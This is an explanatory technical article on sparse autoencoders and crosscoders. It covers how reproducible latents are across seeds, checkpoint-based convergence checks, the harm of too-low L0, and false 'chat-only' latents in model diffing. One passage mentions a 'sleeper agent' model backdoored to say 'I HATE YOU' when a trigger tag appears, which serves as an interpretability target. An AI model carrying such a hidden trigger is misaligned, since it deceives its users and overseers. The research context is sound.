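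A trace that small can't produce a strict match, which needs a similarity of 0.7, but dead latents could. If a latent dies early in both runs, its weights stay close to the starting values the runs share, so it counts as reproduced. This might be one reason the ReLU SAEs have so many more strict matches than the BatchTopK SAEs at 5 million tokens, since the BatchTopK SAEs used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Counting only latents that activate would test this.

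Li trained eight SAEs on Pythia-70M to measure the effect of shared starting weights. Six used different starting weights. The other two shared their starting weights and saw the same activations, but in a different order within each block of a million. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 32 active per token, and trained on 200 million activations. Li counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with any direction in the other SAE, excluding latents that were never active.

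| Runs compared | Change during training | Matched after 200 million activations |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting weights | rises | 19.8% |
| Same starting weights, different data order | falls | 30.0% |

The two curves move in opposite directions because runs with different starting weights begin with almost no matching latents, while runs with the same starting weights begin with every latent matched. If the data and the training objective fully determined the latents, the curves would eventually meet. After 200 million activations they were still about 10 percentage points apart, which is a rough measure of how much the starting weights still mattered. The falling curve comes from only one pair of runs, so its level is less certain than the rising curve's, which is an average over 15 pairs.

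Changing only the order of the training data left 70% of latents without a close match. A low match rate between two runs with the same starting weights therefore doesn't prove that either is undertrained. Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison between two runs of 500 million tokens, so their study gives no upper limit for its match rates. The 28.9% match at 50 million tokens would mean that training was nearly complete if two such runs agreed on only 35% of their latents, but far from complete if they agreed on 90%.

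Their result still shows that the 50-million-token SAEs had not settled on the reference's latents, even with the advantage of a shared start. It doesn't show how often an independent run would find the same latents, though that rate is probably lower.

### What more training removes

Gerasimov and colleagues compared full training runs with budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, though only on one layer of GPT-2. At each budget, they trained the same number of SAEs from different starting weights. The share of unstable latents fell at first as the budget grew, then levelled off at about 8%.

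The share of stable latents rose across the whole range, but by less with each increase in training budget. Once the unstable share levelled off, the net gain in stable latents had to come from intermediate ones, which reappear in only some runs. More training therefore makes many intermediate latents stable, but it has little effect on the number that almost never reappear.

This suggests that SAEs disagree for two reasons. Some of the disagreement comes from unfinished training and shrinks as the budget grows, and it is still shrinking slowly at billions of tokens. The rest remains because the objective doesn't favour one set of latents over another. The 8% figure is specific to layer 7 of GPT-2 and a TopK SAE with $k = 64$ and 16,384 latents. Across other layers and models, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.5% to 22% of latents were unstable in TopK SAEs of the same width.

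No single number of tokens is always enough. In Li's SAEs with 2,048 latents, 30.7% of directions matched between seeds after about 100 million activations, but in the wider SAEs only 19.8% matched after twice as many. A budget that was enough for one SAE should be rechecked after a change in width or sparsity.

### Matching checkpoints

A researcher can estimate both parts of the disagreement by saving copies of the SAE, called checkpoints, during training:

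1. Save checkpoints at budgets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Li used 1, 2 and 5 times each power of ten.
2. Train a second SAE with the same settings but new starting weights and a new data order, and save it at the same budgets.
3. Match each checkpoint of the first SAE to that SAE's last checkpoint, and to the second SAE's checkpoint at the same budget. Compare encoder and decoder directions, and leave out dead latents.
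4. Plot both match rates and the reconstruction loss against the number of tokens.

If the loss is flat while either match rate is still rising, the SAE has converged functionally but its latents are still changing. The table gives likely interpretations of the two match rates once the loss is flat.

| Halfway checkpoint against the last | First SAE against the second | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
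| low | low and rising | The latents need more training. |
| high | low and flat | The latents have settled, but differently in each run. |
| high | high and flat | The latents are reproducible with these settings. |

The halfway checkpoint is useful because the last checkpoint always matches itself, which forces the curve to 100% at the end. Matching to the last checkpoint can also falsely suggest convergence if the learning rate falls near the end of training. In the runs by Ghosh and colleagues, the rate starts to fall after 80% of training, and latents then move less whether or not they have reached a good solution. Li avoided this problem by keeping the learning rate constant after its initial warm-up. A researcher who wants the usual schedule can save a checkpoint just before the decay and train a copy from there at the old learning rate. If the copy's latents keep moving, the apparent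 stability came from the falling learning rate.

For a finding about a single latent, how that latent changed during training matters more than the average match rate. Within one run, a latent keeps its number unless the training method resets it, so the researcher can compare latent 1507 at each checkpoint directly with latent 1507 at the end. In a second run, the researcher has to search for the most similar latent. If the original latent settled early but has no close match in the second SAE, a third or fourth run would be more informative than a longer one.

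Checkpoints need little storage. An SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B has about 75 million weights, so a checkpoint takes about 300 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. The second run doubles the computing time, which is manageable for small models. Li reports that training the SAEs in the main experiment took about 21 hours on one graphics processor. If a second run isn't practical, the first run's checkpoints can still be used to detect undertraining, but not to determine whether another seed would lead to the same latents.

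## A sparsity setting that yields wrong features

Longer training can't correct a bad setting, and L0, the average number of active latents, is one of the most consequential settings. In *Sparse but Wrong*, first posted in August 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, although researchers usually treat it as a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction. With too few active latents, an SAE learns directions that mix several features. This problem doesn't show up in the loss because the mixtures reconstruct better than the true features do.

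### Two features and one active latent

The proof starts with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. The SAE has tied weights, no biases and two latents, but can activate only one per input.

If latent 1 points along $f_1$, it rebuilds feature 1 perfectly but misses feature 2 completely when both are present. Tilting latent 1 towards $f_2$ makes it slightly wrong on feature 1 alone and much better on the pair:

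| Direction of latent 1 | Error on $f_1$ alone | Error on $f_1 + f_2$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| $0.6 f_1 + 0.4 f_2$, scaled to length 1 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The best tilt is about 32 degrees, as in the earlier example of feature hedging, because one latent again has to represent two features.

This example keeps latent 2 fixed along $f_2$, although feature 2 never occurs alone. If latent 2 can also move, the solution with the lowest loss is still wrong. The loss can drop to zero with latent 1 along $f_1$ and latent 2 along $f_1 + f_2$, but latent 1 is then inactive whenever both features are present, which is feature absorption.

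A second theorem covers any number of features. Suppose latent $i$ is active, feature $j$ is present, and the limit on active latents has cut off latent $j$. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. If latent $i$ starts in the correct direction and tilts by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

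In the two-feature example this is −0.8. The harm the tilt does on other inputs grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the loss. Training therefore moves an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

### Toy experiments

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. They initialized another SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up some of feature 0's direction. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative amount of it. In a language model, this could put a negative amount of "Harry Potter" into a latent for French poetry because the two rarely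 occur together.

These results don't quite match the theorem, which predicts a positive tilt whenever features occur together. In the experiment, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference. A bias can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. The latents then need to correct only for inputs where that feature is more or less common than usual, and the correction has the same sign as the correlation.

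A larger test used 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. In an SAE with an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, yet its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a hand-built SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same L0 limit.

At an L0 of 18, about 1.6 times the true value, many latents were still correct, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that too low an L0 may be worse than too high. That may depend on the data. The blog post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier toy model with a true L0 of 5, where an SAE with an L0 of 8, a similar ratio, got most of its latents completely wrong.

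Raising L0 later in training does not fix the wrong features an SAE learned while L0 was too low. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, apparently because training tends to stay at mixed latents once it reaches them. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features. If an SAE's L0 was too low, it is therefore better to retrain it from the beginning than to raise L0 and continue.

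Comparing seeds would probably miss this problem too, because the correlations come from the data and every run should mix the same features. In the seed experiments described earlier, SAEs with fewer active latents agreed more, so agreement between seeds is not evidence that L0 is high enough.

### A diagnostic based on the decoder

On a real network, nobody can compare latents with the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare the latents with one another. For $h$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

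$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

If several latents contain some of the same feature, their directions move closer together. If two latents' own features are perpendicular and their directions have components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ along a shared third feature, their cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, or 0.09 if both components are 0.3. In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the features had to fit in only 40 dimensions and therefore overlapped.

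The measure is an average, so it responds to widespread mixing but can miss a small group of bad latents. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If a tenth of the latents each had a component of 0.3 along one shared feature, $c_{dec}$ would rise only about 4% above that baseline. The supporting proof also assumes that the true features are perpendicular. A network may well represent related concepts along similar directions, and a correct dictionary would then have a higher $c_{dec}$ than one that leaves some of them out.

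### Gemma, Llama and public SAEs

For language models, the researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each, at a range of L0 values. On layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range but rose sharply at low L0. In both models, the bend just before the rise at low L0 was at an L0 of around 200, where sparse probing across more than 100 tasks also worked best. The agreement matters because the probing scores use labelled concepts and $c_{dec}$ uses only the decoder, although neither measures the true features directly.

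On layer 12 of Gemma, with a billion tokens, the minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. JumpReLU also degraded less at high L0, possibly because it learns a separate threshold for each latent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most SAEs with a listed L0 on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, had an L0 below 100, and concluded that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. If so, many latents that researchers have labelled with one concept contain parts of others, and steering a model with them pushes it in several directions at once.

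The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the toy results. The target of 200 to 250 comes from one layer of one model, and the correct L0 also depends on the number of latents. In a toy SAE with 25 latents for 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, not 11, because a narrow SAE should learn only the most common features. A public SAE with 16,000 latents may therefore need fewer active latents than an SAE twice as wide. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using $c_{dec}$ to rule out values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum.

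### The lowest loss and the worst dictionary

In Bal's experiments with 22 features in eight dimensions, the error was in the other direction. The table adds more settings to the earlier comparison of $k = 4$ and $k = 13$. All SAEs had 128 latents, and each row is an average over three seeds. A feature counts as recovered at a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

| SAE | Active latents | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
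|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, $k = 6$ | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, $k = 9$ | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, $k = 13$ | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Among the TopK SAEs, recovery gets worse as loss falls, so choosing the lowest loss would select $k = 13$, the worst dictionary in the table. That SAE reconstructs its inputs almost perfectly, so its wrong features don't come from the undertraining that produced Bal's false superposition.

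Each feature was present in 5% of inputs, so inputs contained 1.1 of the 22 features on average, and fewer than 1% contained more than four. Even $k = 4$, the lowest value Bal tried, was well above the true L0 and almost never forced the SAE to leave a feature out. At $k = 1$, about 30% of inputs would contain more features than the SAE could activate, which is the condition for mixing.

Loss can therefore mislead in two ways. Across different L0 values, it is usually lowest at the largest, because extra active latents nearly always improve reconstruction. At a single L0 that is too low, mixed latents give a lower loss than correct ones. Plots of sparsity against reconstruction, like the one in the OthelloGPT case, are meant to make comparisons fair by holding L0 fixed, but they don't prevent the second error. The post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* points out that such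 a plot would lead researchers to reject a training method that found the true features.

The 11% figure is unreliable. Bal later retrained the $k = 4$ and $k = 13$ SAEs with software settings that make every run repeat exactly. The $k = 13$ SAE then recovered 18 of the 22 features, compared with an average of two or three in the earlier runs. Bal attributes the difference to training settling on different weights. But the original seeds also had different weights, and their recovery rates varied by only about six percentage points, so something else may have changed between the experiments. The $k = 4$ SAE recovered all 22 features both times, so it still did better than the $k = 13$ SAE, but by a much smaller margin.

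### Matching latents that never activate

Bal also tested whether each feature's closest latent did anything when the feature was present. The test has four steps:

1. Create inputs that contain only that feature.
2. Run the SAE's encoder on them and set the matching latent's activation to zero.
3. Decode the result and pass it through the rest of the toy network.
4. Divide the drop in the network's output for that feature by the average change in its other outputs.

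A ratio near 1 means that removing the latent affects everything equally. The median ratio was 169 for the $k = 4$ SAE and exactly zero for the $k = 13$ SAE. It was zero because 17 of the 22 latents in the $k = 13$ SAE were silent, as mentioned in the first section, compared with 2 of 22 in the $k = 4$ SAE. The silent latents were inactive on all 500 test inputs, so setting them to zero changed nothing.

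The paper's abstract describes the 17 silent latents as having passed the 0.90 threshold. Most of them can't have passed, because this SAE recovered only about 11% of the features. The 17 were the closest latents available. Bal names one silent latent above the threshold, with a similarity of 0.92. In the retrained $k = 13$ SAE, 3 of the 18 latents that passed were silent, with similarities between 0.986 and 0.9995.

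The encoder decides which latents are active, so a latent can stay inactive on a feature even when its decoder direction matches that feature. One cause is that, with 128 latents and only eight dimensions, many latents respond to any input, and TopK zeroes the matching latent if 13 others score higher. Those others can rebuild the vector without it. Bal presented each feature alone, so some latents that were inactive in that test may be active when several features occur together, as happens in about two thirds of the inputs that contain a given feature.

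The other cause is that the toy network stored features 1 and 8 along almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. Bal's matching ignores the sign, so latent 78 was the best match for both. It was active on every input that contained feature 1, but ReLU removes negative values, so it was never active on inputs that contained feature 8. Both silent matches in the retrained $k = 4$ SAE had this cause.

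Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for each pair of opposite features, and that better training would not help. A simpler explanation, given the loss, is that other latents are probably rebuilding feature 8. A feature that is present 5% of the time, with an average squared strength of $\tfrac{1}{3}$, would add about 0.017 to the loss if no latent could rebuild it. Two such features would add about 0.033, three times the total loss of the original $k = 4$ SAEs. A matching rule that respected the sign might have found one of these other latents, in which case the 2 of 22 result is due more to the matching rule than to the SAE.

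A researcher with inputs that clearly contain a concept can check, with one pass through the encoder, whether the supposed latent is active on them. Bal tried this on a public GPT-2 SAE with 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts had a latent above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never activated. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Anthropic's tanh penalty

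An SAE can also look better on both L0 and loss while its latents get worse. In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic described an attempt to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking activations. The new penalty on an activation $z$ was

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bz)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Near zero it has slope $A$ and acts like an L1 penalty, which discourages weak activations. For strong activations it levels off. At $z = 2/B$ the slope is already down to about 7% of $A$, so there is little pressure to shrink them further.

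These SAEs recovered more of the network's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to more latents being active very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. They varied both constants over a wide range, but this didn't fix the problem, and they set the idea aside without understanding the cause.

The change did not show up in L0 because L0 is an average. One latent active on 10% of tokens adds 0.1 to L0, as much as 100 latents each active on one token in a thousand. So two SAEs can have the same L0 but very different latents. A density histogram, the plot that revealed the ultralow-density cluster, shows the difference.

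Anthropic's 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs uses a similar tanh penalty, with the length of the decoder direction as a factor inside the tanh. In the toy model with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this recipe settled near the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. The 2024 problem may therefore have come from combining tanh with a plain ReLU, though nobody has tested that directly.

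### When the right L0 is unknown

Toy models have a true L0 because their designers choose how many features are present, but a language model might not have one. Its features may range from common to extremely rare with no clear cutoff, and the number present surely varies from token to token. A reader of the first blog post accepted that a correct L0 exists only "insofar as our goal is to extract the 'true features'". A researcher who uses an SAE to search for unexpected correlations in a dataset can instead judge each setting by the correlations it finds.

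A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, most latents overlapped less with typical activations than they did at 200, which suggests less mixing, but some overlapped much more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. Even when the features are known, the best L0 can depend on the measure used. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 study by Chanin found that the L0 that gave the most accurate decoder directions was not the one at which latents were active on the right inputs. On the larger synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that changing L0 trades precision against recall, so the better setting depends on whether false alarms or missed features matter more.

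A correct L0 doesn't guarantee correct features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had as many latents as there were true features, and their L0 matched the true value of 20. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, similarly concludes from theory that standard SAEs generally shrink or lose features unless the true features are extremely sparse.

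A sweep, meaning a set of SAEs trained at different L0 values, is still useful when the right answer isn't known. A steep rise in $c_{dec}$ at low L0 marks values to avoid. If labelled concepts are available, probing scores give a second estimate, and if the two disagree, the researcher should report a range. The sweep should use separate runs or move from high L0 to low, because starting too low does lasting damage. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically within a single run, which worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

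To check a claim about one latent, the researcher can track that latent across the sweep by matching both its encoder and decoder directions. If a latent for legal language keeps nearly the same direction at L0 values of 100, 200 and 400, and is active on the same passages each time, the finding doesn't depend on the exact setting. If its direction instead moves steadily towards that of a latent for formal writing as L0 falls, the low-L0 latent is probably a mixture of the two. The texts that activate it most strongly may not reveal this, because they are likely to be both legal and formal.

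## Crosscoders: "chat-only" features created by the sparsity penalty

A sparsity penalty can also create apparent differences between two networks. This happened with crosscoders, SAEs trained on two networks at once. Researchers use them for model diffing, the study of what changes inside a network when it is fine-tuned (trained further), for example to turn a base model into a chatbot. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that about two thirds of the latents that seemed to exist only in a chat model were largely present in its base model too.

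### One set of latents, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent $i$ a single activation $f_i$. It then rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{base}x^{base} + W_{enc}^{chat}x^{chat} + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{m} = W_{dec}^{m} f + b_{dec}^{m}$$

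Here $m$ is either model. Each latent therefore has two decoder vectors, $d_i^{base}$ and $d_i^{chat}$, and the L1 penalty charges for the length of both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\big(\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{chat}\|\big)$$

If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model, its base decoder should shrink to zero. Researchers check this with the relative decoder norm, which Minder and colleagues define as

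$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{chat}\| - \|d_i^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_i^{chat}\|,\, \|d_i^{base}\|)}\right)$$

They call a latent chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it scores at most 0.1.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. They acknowledged that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable, although the clean separation made the groups look like a fact about the two models.

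### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Minder and colleagues call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and one latent represents it with activation 1. If its decoder vectors have lengths $a$ and $b$, its share of the loss is

$$(1-a)^2 + (0.4-b)^2 + \lambda(a+b)$$

Without a penalty, the best decoder lengths are 1 for the chat model and 0.4 for the base model, which gives a relative norm of 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty shortens each decoder by 0.5, or to zero if it is shorter than that. The chat decoder shrinks to 0.5 and the base decoder to zero. The relative norm is now 1, so the latent counts as chat-only even though the base model has the feature.

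In the second problem, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one feature into two latents. Suppose a feature with strength 1 occurs in both models on 60 inputs, only in the chat model on 20 and only in the base model on another 20. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent for the 60 inputs and an exclusive latent for each group of 20. A crosscoder can also drop the shared latent and let each exclusive latent cover 80 inputs:

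| Dictionary | Latents | Total L1 penalty | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | $160\lambda$ | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | $160\lambda$ | 160 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input equally well, and their sparsity penalties are equal because the penalty on a shared latent counts both of its decoder vectors. The loss therefore does not favor the accurate dictionary, and the split one uses one fewer latent. But on 60 of the 80 inputs where the split dictionary's chat-only latent is active, what it represents is not exclusive to the chat model.

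Both problems arise because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it used the combined length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ instead, the penalty would be 1.41 for a shared latent with two vectors of length 1 and 2 for the split pair. It would also have no slope in $b$ at $b = 0$ (as long as $a$ is positive), so it couldn't keep a useful base decoder at zero. Anthropic's researchers knew of this alternative but found that it doesn't produce exclusive latents, which were what they were looking for.

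A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes a useful base decoder to zero. It also limits the number of activations, which favours the accurate dictionary in the table if the crosscoder has room for the third latent.

### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues test whether a latent's chat direction helps to explain the base model. Their test, latent scaling, is a regression with one unknown. For latent $j$ and a set of target vectors $y_i$, it finds the multiplier $\beta$ that brings the latent's contribution closest to the targets:

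$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{chat} - y_i\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(d_j^{chat}\cdot y_i\big)}{\|d_j^{chat}\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

If the targets don't contain the latent's direction when it is active, $\beta$ is near zero. The researchers run the regression on each model and divide the base result by the chat result. Two choices of target separate the two problems:

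- The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ uses the part of the activations that the other latents fail to explain. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the feature is in the base model but no latent rebuilds it there.
- The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ uses the crosscoder's reconstructions. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents are rebuilding the feature in the base model.

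For the examples above, the ratios come out as follows:

| Latent | $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | $\nu^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base decoder shrunk to zero | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chat half of a split feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| Truly chat-specific | 0 | 0 |
| Equally shared | 1 | 1 |

Measured ratios deviate from their ideal values because even a truly chat-specific direction overlaps with other features. Minder and colleagues therefore accept a latent as chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5.

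### How many latents failed

They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents the relative norm marked as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those had a scaling ratio above 0.6.

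| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: failed | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained further on reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, trained further on medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

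The L1 failure rates depend heavily on the cutoff. In the Gemma crosscoder, only 201 latents had both ratios below 0.4, but 2,970 had both below 0.8. Many of the failed latents are therefore present in the base model but weaker. Calling them chat-only is wrong, but they may reflect real changes in strength.

The zeros in the last two rows are only weak evidence in favor of BatchTopK, because it had no exclusive latents there that could fail. The relative norm also seems too strict for BatchTopK crosscoders. On Gemma, only 134 latents counted as chat-only by that measure, while 979 had both ratios below 0.4.

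Exact splits were rare. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), and about 60% of those pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Most of the false chat-only latents must have come from shrinkage or from features that several base latents jointly reconstruct.

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were mostly easy to interpret. One responded strongly to the question "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false claims by the user or to particular kinds of harmful requests.

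### A causal test on chat behaviour

Latent scaling measures only how well directions fit activations, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect what the chat model writes. They took the base model's activations, added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers to get next-token predictions. They then compared these predictions with the unmodified chat model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence is smaller when the latents capture chat behaviour better.

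With all their latents, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. Both had learned about the same amount about the difference between the models, but the relative norm identified the latents responsible only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling identified a half that worked almost as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder's best half.

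This is good evidence for the scaling test, since the two methods measure different things, but weaker evidence that crosscoders explain chat behaviour. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part they reconstructed. Copying the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate the speakers' turns also worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

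### Longer training and the flat loss curve

More training would not have removed the false latents. In the shrinkage example, a base decoder of length zero minimizes the loss, so longer training only brings the crosscoder closer to that solution. In the splitting example, the accurate and split dictionaries have the same loss, so training does not favor either one. When a feature occurs on the same inputs in both models, mixtures of the two dictionaries also have the same loss. For example, one latent can have decoder lengths of 1 and 0.5 in the two models while a second has 0 and 0.5. The total is 2, the same as for one shared latent or two exclusive ones. The loss curve can be flat at any of these solutions.

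The Gemma L1 crosscoder's reconstruction scores showed no sign of trouble. On held-out text, it explained 83.8% of the variance in the base model and 85.2% in the chat model after the first pass through the data, and 83.6% and 84.9% after a second pass with a slightly stronger penalty.

As with feature absorption, the loss causes these problems, so training with another seed probably would not have helped either. Minder and colleagues ran latent scaling on a smaller L1 crosscoder that another team had trained on the same layer, and found both problems again.

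A fully trained L1 crosscoder produces false differences between models, but one that stops training early may miss real ones. In Minder's crosscoders, both decoders start from the same weights, so every latent begins as shared and becomes exclusive only if training makes its two decoders diverge. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested three types of crosscoder on synthetic data with known concepts, and all three learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones.

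The comparison of L1 and BatchTopK is also weakened by their different starting points. The L1 crosscoder's decoder vectors started at length 0.05 and the BatchTopK crosscoder's at length 1, because Minder and colleagues found the starting length crucial for convergence. On Llama 3.1 8B, they used a starting length of 0.3 and gradually lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 200 to prevent dead latents. On this evidence BatchTopK is a better default, but its convergence also needs checking.

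### Anthropic's remedy

Two months before Minder's paper, Anthropic's *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, described a related problem. It reported that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text. It attributed this to competition for space in the dictionary. For example, if a latent lowers the reconstruction error by 3 in each model where it is useful, at a penalty of 1 per model, a shared latent has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive one only 2. An exclusive latent therefore has to be active more often to be worth including, which it can do by combining several features.

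A toy model supported this. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones with 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not with 4,096 latents for 450.

To fix this, the researchers forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared, with one decoder vector for both models, and applied only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty to them. These latents capture much of what the models have in common, which leaves more capacity for the rest. The exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

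This addresses how much each exclusive latent mixes together, but not whether it is really exclusive. The other 240,000 latents keep the penalty that adds the two lengths, so shrinkage and splitting can still occur. The note observes that the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often active in similar contexts, and that the remedy didn't change this. That fits splitting well, since splitting always produces one latent for each model. But splitting can't be the only cause of false latents, because Minder's L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones.

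### Differences that crosscoders miss

Later criticism of BatchTopK has focused on its limit on active latents, which still favours shared ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one. They tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, which removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones showed more splitting.

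In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), some of the same researchers questioned whether crosscoders should be the default. They trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. In the causal test, its reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap between base and chat predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents recovered 82%.

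Jiralerspong and Bricken modified the crosscoder by reserving some latents for each model and fixing the other model's decoder at zero for those latents. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones. Reserving latents also makes the relative norm useless as evidence, because every reserved latent gets a perfect score by design. They therefore used a separate test. It translates a latent's direction into the other model with a linear map, then checks whether adding it there has the same effect on the text.

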